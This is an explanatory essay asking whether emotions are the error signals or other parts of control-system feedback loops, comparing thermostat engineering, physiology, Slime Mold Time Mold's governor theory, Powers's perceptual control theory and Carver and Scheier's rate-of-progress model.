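# Are Emotions Feedback Loops? Control Systems, Feeling, and the Hard Cases of Grief and Lust

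## What is a feedback loop, and which part of it could be an emotion?

In a feedback loop, the result of a process influences the process itself. A household thermostat, the standard example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down to reduce the difference. Animal bodies keep blood pressure, blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits in a similar way. Some psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers think emotions can be explained in the same terms. On their view, fear is a feedback loop for keeping danger low, or some part or product of that loop. Their opponents point to grief, where no action can bring back the dead, and to the large amount of bodily regulation that happens without any feeling.

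The dispute is hard to settle partly because "emotions are feedback loops" can mean many things. A loop has several parts that behave differently over time, and a theorist may equate emotion with any one of them.

### The parts of a thermostat

*The Mind in the Wheel*, an online essay series by Slime Mold Time Mold, holds that emotions are the error signals of control systems. It begins with a house at 68 °F whose thermostat is set to 72 °F. A sensor reads the temperature, and a comparator finds the difference between that reading and the target, called the set point. This difference, four degrees, is the error signal. The output (physiologists say "effector") then runs the furnace or the air conditioning. The temperature of the house is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop keeps near its target. Disturbances such as open doors, ovens and sunshine keep changing the temperature,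 so the loop has to stay active even after the house reaches 72 °F.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control in animals and machines, used "negative" to describe feedback that opposes what the system is already doing, with no implication that it is unpleasant. A thermostat provides negative feedback when it heats a cooling house.

If someone ties a string around the metal coil that senses temperature in an old thermostat, so that it always reads 60 °F, the furnace will keep running however hot the house gets. A feedback loop controls its sensor's reading, and it controls the world only to the extent that the reading is accurate. This fits a control theory of emotion fairly well, since people can be terrified even when they are safe.

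Some devices have a sensor and an output but no feedback loop. Dubberly (2020), in *Systems Theory in Design*, gives the example of a lamp that turns on when it gets dark, but whose sensor doesn't detect the lamp's effect. Engineers call this open-loop control. A startle at a loud bang may also be open-loop, because jumping doesn't change the noise.

*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) proposes a stricter test for bodies. A regulatory system must contain a sensor, a mechanism that sets the normal range, an error detector, a controller that interprets the error, and effectors. Blood pressure passes this test because stretch receptors in the arteries measure it. Heart rate doesn't, because although the nervous system constantly changes it to hold blood pressure steady, nothing in that system measures it directly. The paper calls blood pressure the "regulated"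 variable and reserves "controlled" for quantities like heart rate, which can confuse readers from engineering. So a frightened person's pounding heart is probably an output, and if fear protects anything, it has to be something other than heart rate.

### Gain and the error that remains

Loops differ in how hard they push. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, the set point is 20 °C, and the heater adds K degrees of warmth for every degree of error. K is the loop's gain. Write e for the error, the set point minus the room's temperature. The heater lifts the room from 10 to 10 + Ke, so

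e = 20 − (10 + Ke) = 10 − Ke, and therefore e = 10/(1 + K).

| Gain K | Remaining error (°C) | Room temperature (°C) | Warmth added by the heater (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 9.9 |

The error never quite reaches zero, because in this design the error is the only thing that keeps the heater on. Åström and Murray (2020) derive the same rule in their engineering textbook, *Feedback Systems*, and show gains of 1, 2 and 5 leaving errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 after a change of one unit in the target. They also show why the gain can't be raised indefinitely. The room takes time to respond, so a strong correction overshoots before the sensor registers its effect, and the system begins to swing; their example becomes unstable at a gain of 8. Wiener compared a badly designed thermostat with a patient whose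 damaged cerebellum makes the hand swing past an offered cigarette, then past it again in the other direction.

Physiologists have estimated the gain of some of the body's feedback loops. The reflex that steadies arterial pressure has a gain of about 2, so it lets through about a third of a disturbance. Body temperature control in moderately cold weather has a gain of about 33, so it lets through about a thirty-fourth.

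A stronger loop leaves a smaller error, and a loop that held its variable perfectly would leave no error to feel. If the strength of a feeling follows the size of the error, strong feelings should come mainly from variables the body controls weakly or slowly. Cold seems to contradict this, because a person in a winter wind feels very cold even though the core of the body hardly cools. A defender can reply that the body also senses temperature at the skin, as Modell and colleagues note, and that the skin is much less well protected. That may be right, but it changes which variable the error belongs to, and a theory has to name its variable before anyone can test it.

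Many real controllers avoid the leftover error altogether. The standard industrial design adds three terms:

u = k<sub>p</sub>e + k<sub>i</sub>∫e dt + k<sub>d</sub> de/dt

Here u is the output and the three k's are separate gains. The first term responds to the present error, as in the table. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps changing until the error is zero. With this term, the heater in the example settles at the full 10 degrees of warmth and the room stays at exactly 20. The output therefore remains high even though there is no error. Such loops are common. In a survey of more than 100 Chinese power-plant units that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4% of the controllers combined a proportional term with an integral term. Anyone who expects such a loop to involve a feeling of strain would have to link that feeling to the output or the accumulated sum.

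The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, which makes it a crude forecast. If a room is 2 degrees too cold and warming by 1 degree every ten minutes, a controller that looks ten minutes ahead acts on an error of 1 degree. This term is sensitive to noise because a small jitter in the sensor looks like rapid change.

### Loops that amplify, and balances without a target

In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Dubberly's examples are a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the system howls, and the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, in which each killing led to another. Positive feedback can also make a good situation keep getting better. The process continues until something outside it or a limit of its own stops it.

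The two kinds of feedback often occur in one device. Early engineers built the integral term by filtering a controller's output and feeding it back positively, so that the output could persist after the error had gone. Wiener's sketch of emotion also includes a feedback mechanism that, as he described it, amplifies. It involves "affective tone", a scale from pain to pleasure. A rise in tone favors whatever the nervous system is then doing and gives those processes more power to raise the tone further. Wiener claimed only that conditioned reflexes could work this way.

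A value can stay steady without anything aiming at it. Suppose the same room has no heater, but one wall adjoins a neighbor's flat at 20 °C. If heat passes through that wall four times as easily as through the outer walls, the room settles at 18 °C, the same as with the thermostat at a gain of 4. When the outside temperature drops by 5 degrees, both rooms cool by 1 degree. The second room does this without a sensor, comparator or stored target. It has only a settling point, a level at which opposing influences balance. The string around the coil would distinguish the two rooms, because it disrupts the first room's temperature by fooling a sensor that the second room lacks.

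Biologists face this problem with body weight. In *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, Speakman and Hall compare several rival accounts, including one in which the apparent regulation of body fat around a reference point is an illusion. Similarly, a person's slow return to an ordinary mood after bad news might reflect a target for mood, or only the shock fading as ordinary life continues.

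### Homeostasis and allostasis

The comparison between bodies and control devices developed over about twenty years. In the 1920s, the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the way bodies keep variables such as temperature within the range that life needs. Wiener explained the thermostat, the steam-engine governor and the reaching hand with one theory. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a machine that keeps its "essential variables" in range by changing whatever else it can control, through trial and error, until they recover, and he later recognized this as feedback.

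In *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out that Cannon chose "homeo-" (similar) over "homo-" (same) to leave room for variation, and that the set point came later, with engineering control theory. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that physiologists still mostly do not know which cells or molecules generate a set point. They know that certain systems behave as though one existed, and that it can move. In a fever, the target for body temperature rises, which is why a feverish person can shiver at 38 °C.

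Allostasis is regulation that acts ahead of an expected disturbance, or changes the target to suit it. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988. In a diagram by Sterling (2004), homeostasis senses a deviation and feeds back a correction, while allostasis predicts what level the body will need and overrides the local feedback. *Allostasis* (2012) calls error correction by feedback inherently inefficient, since it starts only after something has gone wrong. Ramsay and Woods record the objection that homeostasis already included all of this, and note that writers on allostasis disagree about what the word means. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, argue that a narrow reading of homeostasis, as feedback around set points, makes every change look like something to resist.

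The dispute matters to anyone looking for errors behind feelings. Blood glucose dips shortly before a meal. On one reading, the dip is a deviation and eating corrects it. On the other, which Ramsay and Woods describe, the animal already expects the meal and secretes insulin early to blunt the rise in glucose from the food. Both readings fit the same measurements, but only the first includes an error that hunger could signal. A theorist can instead speak of a predicted error, and fear almost has to be described that way, since it is most useful before the animal is bitten. But a predicted error concerns a state that no sensor has yet measured.

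### Emotion, feeling, mood, affect and valence

The psychological terms are less settled than the engineering ones. A behaviorist named Meyer expected science to drop the term "emotion" by 1950, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which still describes the main concepts as controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories by whether they treat emotions as experiences, evaluations or motivations, and says all three traditions face counterexamples. Theorists mostly agree about what emotions are typically like, according to the Open Encyclopedia's survey of the philosophy, but disagree about what emotions are.

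Affect is the general term for emotions, moods, pleasures, pains and bodily urges such as thirst. An emotion is a state, such as fear or grief, that changes body, attention and action together. Theorists disagree about whether it must also be conscious. A feeling is the conscious experience of an affective state. Moods last longer than emotions and need not be about anything in particular. A drive is a measure of how far the body's state is from its set points, treated as a source of motivation. Incentive motivation is wanting that an attractive object or cue arouses without any bodily deficit.

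Authors differ in what they call an emotion. Slime Mold Time Mold count thirst, cold and the need to urinate as emotions. Many neuroscientists would call thirst a drive, and some of them use "emotion" for a program of bodily changes that can happen without being felt. A thermostat-like mechanism for thirst is therefore good evidence for a theory of emotion in the broad sense that includes thirst, but rather weak evidence about grief.

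Valence, the good-or-bad aspect of an affective state, is different from the sign of an error, though the two are easily confused. Being too hot and being too cold are errors of opposite sign, but both are unpleasant, so the sign cannot be what makes an error feel bad.

### Five things an emotion could be

An emotion might be the whole loop, the controlled variable, the error, the error's rate of change, or a state that feedback sustains. The room with a gain of 4 helps distinguish these possibilities. Someone switches the thermostat on when the room is at 10 °C, and the temperature climbs to 18 °C and stays there.

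| Candidate | Course as the room warms | A matching emotion would |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loop | Present throughout | exist in calm as well as in crisis |
| The controlled variable | Rises from 10 to 18 and stays | track how well things stand |
| The error | Falls from 10 to 2 and stays | fade with success, though not entirely |
| The error's rate of change | Greatest at the start, then nil | accompany improvement or decline and vanish when things are steady |
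| A state that feedback sustains | None in this simple loop | outlast whatever set it off |

Treating the whole loop as the emotion fits the fact that fear involves sensing, judging and acting together. However, Modell and colleagues stress that homeostatic control signals are always present and do not ordinarily work like an on/off switch, whereas people have long stretches of calm between episodes of fear. A defender could say that the emotion is the loop only while it is highly active, but would then need to explain how active it must be.

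An emotion is a natural candidate for the controlled variable when people manage their own moods. If someone puts on music to feel less gloomy, their behavior controls the gloom. The same gloom could also be an error in another loop, since loops can stack. When a person who feels cold turns up the thermostat, for example, the body's loop works by changing the set point of the heating's loop. So we may need to specify the loop before we can say whether an emotion is an error or a controlled variable.

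The difference between error and rate of change is clearest when a bad situation is improving. Someone deep in debt who is paying it off quickly should be miserable if feeling follows the error, which is still large, but fairly cheerful if it follows the rate at which the error is shrinking. Unlike the other candidates, a state that feedback sustains can continue when no discrepancy remains. Neuroscientists call one form of it a line attractor, a pattern of neural activity that feedback can hold at any of many levels after its trigger has gone. Anger that outlasts an insult is the obvious emotion to check for this pattern.

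The answer may differ from one emotion to another. *The Human Affectome*, a 2024 framework for affective research, divides affective phenomena into processes that adjust to a person's comfort zone and features that monitor the adjustment. Under this scheme, different affective states would correspond to different parts of the loop.

### Four strengths of claim

A theorist also has to say how closely emotions are tied to loops. On the strongest natural reading of the slogan, emotions are feedback loops, or are one of the parts just listed. A single emotion with no loop behind it would refute this claim. So would an emotion that behaves differently from the loop or part it is supposed to be, for example by growing while the error shrinks. It is hard to prove that an emotion has no loop, because a defender can always suggest a hidden variable that the emotion controls. The five-part test of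 Modell and colleagues helps here, because anyone who proposes such a variable should be able to say what senses it, what its target is, and which actions return it to that target.

The converse claim, that every such loop is an emotion, is false if even one such loop involves no emotion. A thermostat is one possible counterexample, but the muscle stretch reflex and the regulation of copper in the blood are less contentious. Slime Mold Time Mold mention copper themselves and restrict their claim to loops that drive outward behavior and, in one formulation, to signals in conscious awareness. This restriction excludes copper regulation, but if awareness distinguishes an emotion from a copper level, the loop alone doesn't explain the difference.

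A weaker claim is that emotions need feedback loops. Fire needs oxygen without being oxygen, and an emotion might likewise depend on regulation without being any part of it. A person or animal that still had the emotion when the relevant loop was missing or disabled would count against this claim, but a mere mismatch in timing or strength between the loop and the emotion would not.

The weakest claim is that emotions and loops merely occur together, perhaps because evolution gave both to animals that move about and have needs. One exception cannot refute a correlation, so evidence against this claim would have to show that emotions are no more common where such loops operate than where they don't. An experiment could also show that the two do more than occur together, if changing a loop's set point or gain reliably changed the emotion in the direction and at the time that the theory predicts.

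## Is an emotion the error signal of a control system?

In *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, the pseudonymous group Slime Mold Time Mold describe how their work on obesity led them to control systems. They had treated body weight as something the body defends around a set point, and then began to notice the same pattern in many other places. In 2025 they published the series *The Mind in the Wheel*, which defines an emotion as "the error signal in a behavioral biological control system". "Behavioral" means that the system works through what the animal does, such as drinking or running away. The group call each such system a governor, after the steam-engine device.

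### Thirst and the zero test

Slime Mold Time Mold find the error in any governor by looking for whatever successful behavior drives to zero. Their example is thirst. The brain monitors plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, which rises as the body loses water. In people it stays at around 280–295 milliosmoles per kilogram. When someone short of water drinks, osmolality returns to that range and stays there, so the range must be the target. Thirst drops to zero, so it must be the error. The output can be as simple as a pond animal opening its mouth or as complicated as an elephant digging a well in the dry season.

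The case is persuasive because osmolality and thirst can be measured separately. A physiologist can measure osmolality in a blood sample without asking whether anyone is thirsty, then check whether thirst follows the distance between osmolality and its target. Falling to zero when a thirsty person gets a drink would not be enough to show that a quantity is an emotion, because the person's distance from the tap also falls to zero.

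Temperature needs two governors in this scheme, one against cold and one against heat. William Powers, an engineer who developed an earlier control theory of behavior, explained that a neural comparator can register an error in only one direction, so a range with two ends needs two comparators. Slime Mold Time Mold add that a sick person sometimes feels too hot and too cold at once, which a single system couldn't produce. Having two governors also explains how errors of opposite sign can both be unpleasant, since each governor has only one kind of error. Some governors have no partner, such as the one for the bladder, which can be too full but never too empty.

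### From thirst to shame

Fear is modelled the same way, but with a more complicated sensor. A process in the brain combines cues, such as a shape or sound like a tiger's, into an estimate of danger. A comparator compares this estimate with an acceptable level, and fear is the amount by which the estimate exceeds that level. Disgust is the error for signs of poison or disease. Shame is "probably" the error when a person's social status is too low. The group assign sadness, loneliness and guilt to other social variables, which they don't name.

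They expect the pattern to extend this far because animals already had governors for salt, heat and danger when some of them began to live in groups, and copying a working mechanism is easier than evolving a new kind. This makes social governors plausible, but it isn't evidence that any exist. Danger and status also have no unit like the milliosmole. If the only way to tell how much danger a brain registers is to see how frightened its owner is, then fear is the only observable quantity in "fear is danger minus acceptable danger", and the theorist can adjust the other two to fit any amount of fear.

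In the interview, the group predicted from the control-system view that behavior should start to change at some discoverable level of danger, that this level may differ between people, and that some substances may shift it. Spencer Greenberg, the host, proposed a rival view in which emotions are more like eyes and ears. Each one detects a type of situation and switches on behavior that helped in such situations in the past. But a detector also has a threshold, which could vary between people or shift with a drug, so finding a threshold for fear would not distinguish between the two views.

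### Many governors, one body

An animal can't flee, eat and sleep at the same time, so some mechanism has to choose among the actions that would reduce its various errors. Slime Mold Time Mold describe this choice as a vote. Each governor adds weight to actions that have reduced its error and subtracts weight from actions that would increase it, and larger errors carry more weight. Slime Mold Time Mold suspect that the basal ganglia add up the votes. These structures deep in the brain hold back all movements except the selected one.

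The action with the most votes wins if its votes pass a "gate" and it leads by a large enough margin. The gate reduces small votes to zero, so a slightly hungry person doesn't leave the house for food. Without that margin, no action wins. If drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person stands still and misses the bus. On this view, a term paper is hard to write because no governor's error depends on it.

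The group's example of two governors in conflict is sparrows approaching bread near someone's feet. Hunger pushes the birds forward and fear pushes them back, and for a while they stop at a certain distance. That distance is a settling point because neither governor stores a target for it, and it should shrink as the birds get hungrier. So an observer can't tell how much danger a sparrow accepts from where it stops without also measuring its hunger.

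The group is unsure whether votes depend on the present error or on the change in error that an action would bring. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, gives a relevant example in *Re SMTM*, his reply to the series. He sometimes doesn't drink water now so that he won't need a toilet later. His bladder's error is zero at the time, so if votes depended on the present error, the bladder governor should cast no vote. The predictive version explains this case, and also why a person who is in no pain avoids a hot stove. But pain is then influencing behavior while the pain signal is at zero. The person avoids the stove because of a forecast of an error, and by the group's definition a forecast is not an emotion.

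The group admit that curiosity fits neither version well. It can take priority over sleep or sex, yet acting on it often makes it stronger. They suggest that it is a special drive toward actions whose results are hardest for the governors to predict.

### Why happiness fails the test

Hunger counts as an emotion because eating drives it to zero. More exactly, it counts as several, because an animal can hunger for salt as well as calories, as a moose does when it licks salt off a car. Sleepiness and the need to urinate also qualify. Happiness doesn't, because a control system acts to eliminate its error signal, and people don't try to get rid of their happiness.

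Slime Mold Time Mold instead define happiness as what results when a governor corrects an error. A cold, hungry and exhausted hiker who reaches a warm lodge corrects several large errors in quick succession and is overjoyed. Joy, excitement and pride are all this signal in different circumstances. No governor regulates happiness. The group think it may exist to indicate whether an animal's habits are working, so that the animal carries on when it has plenty of happiness and tries something else when it has very little.

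Happiness also fades. In their illustration, 100 points today become 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after. They don't claim to know the real rate, but the arithmetic shows what such a model implies. Someone who gains c points every day, and loses half of the total overnight, approaches a level of

c + c/2 + c/4 + … = 2c.

A person who gains 100 points a day levels off at 200, and one who gains 10 levels off at 20. A person whose every need is met immediately has no errors to correct, and so has little to gain. The group use this to explain why the idle rich often find life empty, and they suggest that perfect comfort can lead to depression. Byrnes doubts this and would like to see statistics. As he understands it, depression often starts after something goes wrong, such as a death in the family.

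The model does not easily explain why faster corrections feel better. The group say that gulping a glass of ice water on a hot day is far more pleasant than sipping it over an hour. If happiness equals the size of the correction, both drinkers gain the same number of points. If those points fade with a half-life of a day, the sipper's total would peak less than 2% below the gulper's, so fading can't explain the difference either. Happiness would have to depend on the speed of the correction as well as its size.

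Later in the series, Slime Mold Time Mold try other formulas for happiness. One multiplies the correction by the sum of all the person's errors, so that a drink of water brings more happiness to someone who is lost, hungry and in pain. Another counts only the part of the correction that the governor did not predict, which would explain why the hundredth identical sandwich is less exciting than the first. They concede that this can't be a complete explanation, since a big enough correction usually pleases people even when they expected it.

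### Copernicus and the word "emotion"

The theory counts needing the toilet as an emotion but not happiness, and many readers will feel that it has changed the subject. The group answers that scientific revolutions often change what words cover, and borrows an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Before Copernicus, "planet" meant a light that wanders in the sky, so the sun and the moon were planets and the earth was not. Afterward it came to mean a body that goes around the sun. The sun became a star, the moon a satellite and the earth a planet, though calling the earth a planet must have sounded absurd at first.

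They add that "emotion" is a fairly young word, since English speakers before the 1830s would have said "passions" or "sentiments". Their usage doesn't contradict that of specialists either, because specialists haven't settled on one. According to The Transmitter's *emotion research has a communication conundrum*, the dispute over terms has continued even after *The Human Affectome*, which more than 170 authors produced together.

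Byrnes replies that the new definition has "approximately zero overlap" with the everyday one. It excludes happiness and includes bodily urges that most people would call feelings. He doubts that it even covers anger and sadness, since angry or sad people often seem to look for more reasons to be so. "Approximately zero" is too strong, because fear, disgust and shame fit both definitions, but it is fair to ask how much of the old category survives. Five of the seven ancient planets were still planets after Copernicus, and the new grouping came with an explanation of why planets sometimes appear to move backward across the sky. A new category of emotions would need to come with a comparable explanation of something about fear or shame.

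Defining "emotion" as "error signal that drives behavior" also makes the claim that emotions are error signals true by definition. No fact about joy or grief can refute it, because a state that doesn't fit no longer counts as an emotion. The factual question is which of the states that people already call emotions are error signals. The group don't insist on the word, and told Clearer Thinking that anyone who dislikes calling hunger an emotion can call it a feeling.

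### Powers: feeling the body get ready

Powers had connected emotion with error signals decades earlier, but he did not treat them as the same thing. His *Behavior: The Control of Perception* set out perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to keep their perceptions at the levels they want. The first edition (Powers, 1973) omitted its chapter on emotion, but a later edition includes it. *On emotions and PCT* (Powers, 2007) summarizes the idea in three pages.

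In this theory, control loops form a hierarchy, and higher loops work by setting the targets of lower ones. Suppose someone wants to be far from a growling dog and sees that it is close. That error changes the targets of lower loops. Somewhere near the midbrain, the commands divide into two branches. One goes to the muscles and makes the person run. The other goes through the hypothalamus and the glands, and prepares the body to run by changing heart rate, breathing and metabolism. Feelings are perceptions of these bodily changes, and an emotion is those feelings together with the perceptions and goals that led to them.

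So the error causes the emotion but is not the emotion itself. This helps explain why terror and exhilaration can involve nearly the same bodily sensations. The body prepares in much the same way for both, and they differ in whether the person wants what is happening.

In Powers's account, emotion also depends on whether action is blocked. If a person can run from danger, the body uses up its preparation and the error shrinks, often before anyone would speak of an emotion. If something prevents the action, the preparation persists and becomes unpleasant. Suppose two people perceive the same degree of danger, but one is free to run and the other is strapped to a chair. They should be equally afraid if fear is the error, whereas Powers's account implies that the one in the chair should feel worse. This would be difficult to test fairly, because being strapped down makes most situations more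 dangerous.

Powers's version accounts better for feelings about things a person controls with high gain, where a small error produces a large output. For Powers, these are the things that matter most to the person, and feeling follows the bodily part of the output. If feelings were the errors themselves, people should feel least about whatever they guard most closely, because a high-gain loop leaves little error.

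He says less about pleasant emotions. He suggests that a pleasant emotion may be a sense of the body's state coming into harmony with behavior, then drops the subject, noting that "People do not seek counseling to cure them of pleasant emotions." He also holds that an emotion exists whenever there is an error, conscious or not, and that people use emotion words only for larger errors. That leaves no sharp boundary between fear and the small corrections a driver makes to stay in lane.

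Academic psychology has a similar theory. In *Response Evaluation Theories*, Moors (2022) explains what people call emotions through a cycle that begins when someone detects a discrepancy between a stimulus and a goal, which then activates a second goal. She defends this theory in *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026). Like Powers, she puts a discrepancy at the start of the process and does not equate it with the emotion.

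### Pleasures that correct nothing

Byrnes agrees that the brain contains feedback control and that finding people's innate drives should be a priority. His main objection to the definition of happiness is that no example could count against it. He first separates happiness, which is a mood, from pleasure, which is a feeling. Emptying a full bladder is a pleasure, but few people would call it happiness. He then asks which error various pleasures correct. Sex might correct a lack of sex, and a brownie sundae a lack of sugar, salt and fat. By the same reasoning, heroin corrects "insufficient heroin", and a fine view corrects a lack of fine views.

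If the only evidence of a deficit is that someone enjoyed having it filled, then "corrected error" is just another name for pleasure, and no pleasure could count against the theory.

Heroin is the easier of the two cases to answer. The drug might set off the signal that normally follows a correction, much as a string around a thermostat's coil produces a false reading, so there would be no need to posit a shortage of heroin. But the same reply is available to any theory of what pleasure normally signals, so it doesn't favor this one. Pleasure at a scenic view is harder to explain, because nothing obviously sets off the signal falsely. A walker who turns a corner and is delighted by a valley did not, as far as anyone can tell, lack the sight of one a minute before.

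Byrnes proposes that pleasure is a brain signal that "something good is happening right now". Correcting a bodily imbalance is one important kind of good thing, and "relief" is the concept people learn for the pleasure that comes with it. The advantage of this proposal is that it doesn't require every pleasure to begin with a lack, so it can account for enjoying a scenic view without inventing a need for views. But it also commits him to less, and until someone specifies what the brain treats as good, it can be made to fit about as many cases as the formula he criticizes.

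Roller coasters and saunas might separate the two proposals. Slime Mold Time Mold think people seek out such discomforts because they can end them at will, and ending them corrects an error. Byrnes thinks people simply enjoy the ride. If Slime Mold Time Mold are right, most of the pleasure should come when the fear subsides or the bather leaves the heat, whereas Byrnes's view predicts that much of it should come before then. Moment-to-moment ratings would help test this, although a roller coaster also provides many small moments of relief during the ride.

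Byrnes also questions whether a governor has a single signal that could be the emotion. In the diagram he describes in *Re SMTM*, a full bladder causes a sensation, displeasure at that sensation, a pull on attention and reflexes in the body. Some of these can occur without the others. Slime Mold Time Mold themselves describe Jo Cameron, who notices when she has been cut or burned but doesn't mind, and who called childbirth "a tickle". If pain is an error signal, it isn't obvious whether she has that signal.

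### What would count as a set point?

Greenberg took the worry about circularity further and asked whether control theory can be made to fit almost anything, just as ancient astronomers could match almost any planetary path by adding circles to circles. The group replied that paradigms can't be disproven, only found useful or not, and that they would not be disappointed if a century of research showed that nothing in the mind works by feedback control. That may be a reasonable attitude to a research program, but a claim that a particular feeling is the error in a particular loop can be wrong, and some of the group's own proposals are easier to refute than others.

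Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that a behavior no known drive explains may point to a drive of its own. They cite zoos and cat pictures as signs of a possible drive to look at animals, and secret tunnelers and the popularity of *Minecraft* as signs of a possible drive to dig. But a drive inferred only from digging doesn't explain the digging. They are stricter about vitamin C, concluding that people have no governor for it because, as far as anyone knows, sailors with scurvy did not crave lemons despite their severe need for it.

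The group quote a general test from Powers for identifying which variable a person is controlling. An experimenter guesses the variable and then disturbs it. If the guess is right, the person's actions will oppose the disturbance; otherwise, the variable will drift unopposed. The group add some tests of their own. For example, if a craving for bananas, avocados and spinach disappears after a drink of potassium chloride, the craving was probably for potassium.

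They also say that someone with a drive to look at animals would get their fill of the zoo and go home, make do with geese in the park if they couldn't go, and become nearly frantic if they saw no animals at all. The same predictions could be tested for fine views. Going home is weak evidence of a need, because people also leave when they're bored. It would be much better evidence if the desire grew with deprivation and only suitable substitutes satisfied it.

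Byrnes thinks behavior alone will rarely settle whether an innate governor exists. If people short of iodine turn out to prefer iodized salt, they may have an iodine governor, or they may have learned that this salt makes them feel less run-down. He would be convinced by a specific group of brain cells, a plausible account of what it does, and experiments that trace its connections or manipulate it. He thinks hunger neurons and a circuit for loneliness in rodents already meet this standard, which he allows may be stricter than necessary. The standard also partly addresses a different question from whether a control loop exists, because a learned preference can still hold a variable steady. Learning therefore counts against an innate governor more than against a control loop.

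Proving that a feedback loop exists would not show that the feeling is its error signal. To test that, researchers would have to change the error and see whether the feeling changes too. Thirst allows a fairly direct test. The group suggests dehydrating people until each is the same distance from their target osmolality, then measuring how hard they work for water. (Their example mistakenly lowers osmolality from 280 to 275, but dehydration raises it.) If thirst is the error signal, reported thirst should follow the distance from each person's own target more closely than it follows osmolality itself. Fever allows another test, because people should begin to feel cold once their target temperature has risen but their actual temperature hasn't yet changed.

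An equivalent experiment on fear would have to change the acceptable level of danger while perceived danger stayed the same, which nobody can do without a measure of perceived danger that doesn't rely on fear. The group face this problem with a patient known as SM, whose amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, is severely damaged. She feels almost no fear but still feels short of air when she is suffocating, which they take as strong evidence that fear and suffocation have separate governors. They can't tell whether her fear governors are missing or are intact but never receive a perception of danger.

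## Does feeling track how fast an error shrinks?

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier link feeling to how fast people approach their goals, rather than to the distance left. In *Control Processes and Affect* (1998), they explain good and bad feelings by an internal mechanism with two feedback loops.

The first loop compares a person's present situation with a goal and produces behavior that shrinks the difference. The second loop measures how quickly that difference is shrinking and compares the rate with a standard, and affect is the resulting error. *Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, 2006), which Carver and Scheier co-wrote, explains that people feel good when they are doing better than they need to and bad when they are doing worse.

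To put this in symbols, let e be the distance to the goal, so that v = −de/dt is the rate at which it shrinks. If v<sub>0</sub> is the standard, then

affect = v − v<sub>0</sub>.

Three people writing 200-page theses show how this differs from the view that feeling is the first loop's error.

| Writer | Pages left at the start of the week | Pages expected this week | Pages written | v − v<sub>0</sub> |
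|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 180 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Chloe | 100 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Ana has hardly started but should feel good, while Ben has almost finished and should feel bad. If feeling were the first loop's error, Ben would feel best. Chloe writes as many pages as Ana but feels neither good nor bad, because she expected to write that many. The standard industrial controller also responds to an error's rate of change, but it has no target for that rate. If feeling worked the same way, Chloe would be as pleased as Ana.

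The theory also covers things people want to avoid, which Rasmussen and colleagues call "anti-goals". Someone escaping a danger should feel relief if they are escaping quickly enough and anxiety if they are too slow. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, a chapter on the model, lists this among the model's unusual predictions, because approach and avoidance can each produce both good and bad feelings.

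Whether a given rate of progress should feel good or bad depends on the standard it is compared with, and papers describe that standard differently. Rasmussen and colleagues describe it as the progress a person needs to make. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), which Carver also co-wrote, describes it as expected or intended progress. Suppose a student needs to write five pages a week to meet her deadline, expects to write two, and writes three. She should feel bad if the standard is what she needs and good if it is what she expects. Carver and Scheier also allow the standard to change with experience, which could explain why fast progress stops being exciting. A fair test therefore has to specify the standard in advance.

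Carver and Scheier claim to explain feeling, at least in the sense of predicting when it will be good or bad, but they don't explain why comparing two rates should feel like anything.

### Improving, declining and staying level

The earliest evidence came from *Velocity Relation*, in which Hsee and Abelson (1991) described pairs of imagined outcomes and asked people which would satisfy them more. In one pair, a student's class standing rose from the 30th percentile to the 70th over either three weeks or six, and people preferred the faster rise. They also preferred reaching a high level to having been there all along, and a small, fast improvement to a larger, slower one. With losses, they preferred a slow fall to a fast one, and a salary that had always been low to one that had dropped to the same level.

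The choice of a small, fast improvement over a large, slow one is the strongest evidence that speed matters, because someone who cared only about the final level or the total gain should have chosen the large one. However, the participants were predicting their satisfaction with outcomes laid out on paper, where the speed of change was hard to miss. Another questionnaire study from the same year, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction depended on both the level of an outcome and its rate of change. The rate mattered more when the question described the outcome as a change, so the wording may explain some of its effect. It also mattered more for things people enjoy for their own sake than for things that are a means to something else.

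*Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect* (Lawrence, Carver and Scheier, 2002) tested real moods. Participants worked through several blocks of a task so ambiguous that they couldn't judge their own performance, and the experimenters gave them false scores. Some people's scores climbed from a low start to 50% correct, others' fell from a high start to 50%, and a third group's began and ended at 50%. Participants rated their mood after the last block, when everyone had the same score. People whose scores had climbed reported better moods than the group whose scores stayed level, and people whose scores had fallen reported worse ones.

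This is good evidence against the view that mood depends only on the present distance from a goal, because that distance was the same for everyone at the end. Total success can't explain the result either, because the people whose scores climbed had been told of more failures along the way than those whose scores fell, and they still felt better. But the experiment doesn't show that mood depends on a comparison with a standard rate. People might have compared their latest score with their earlier ones, or expected the trend to continue. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving everyone the same rising scores after leading some people to expect a faster rise.

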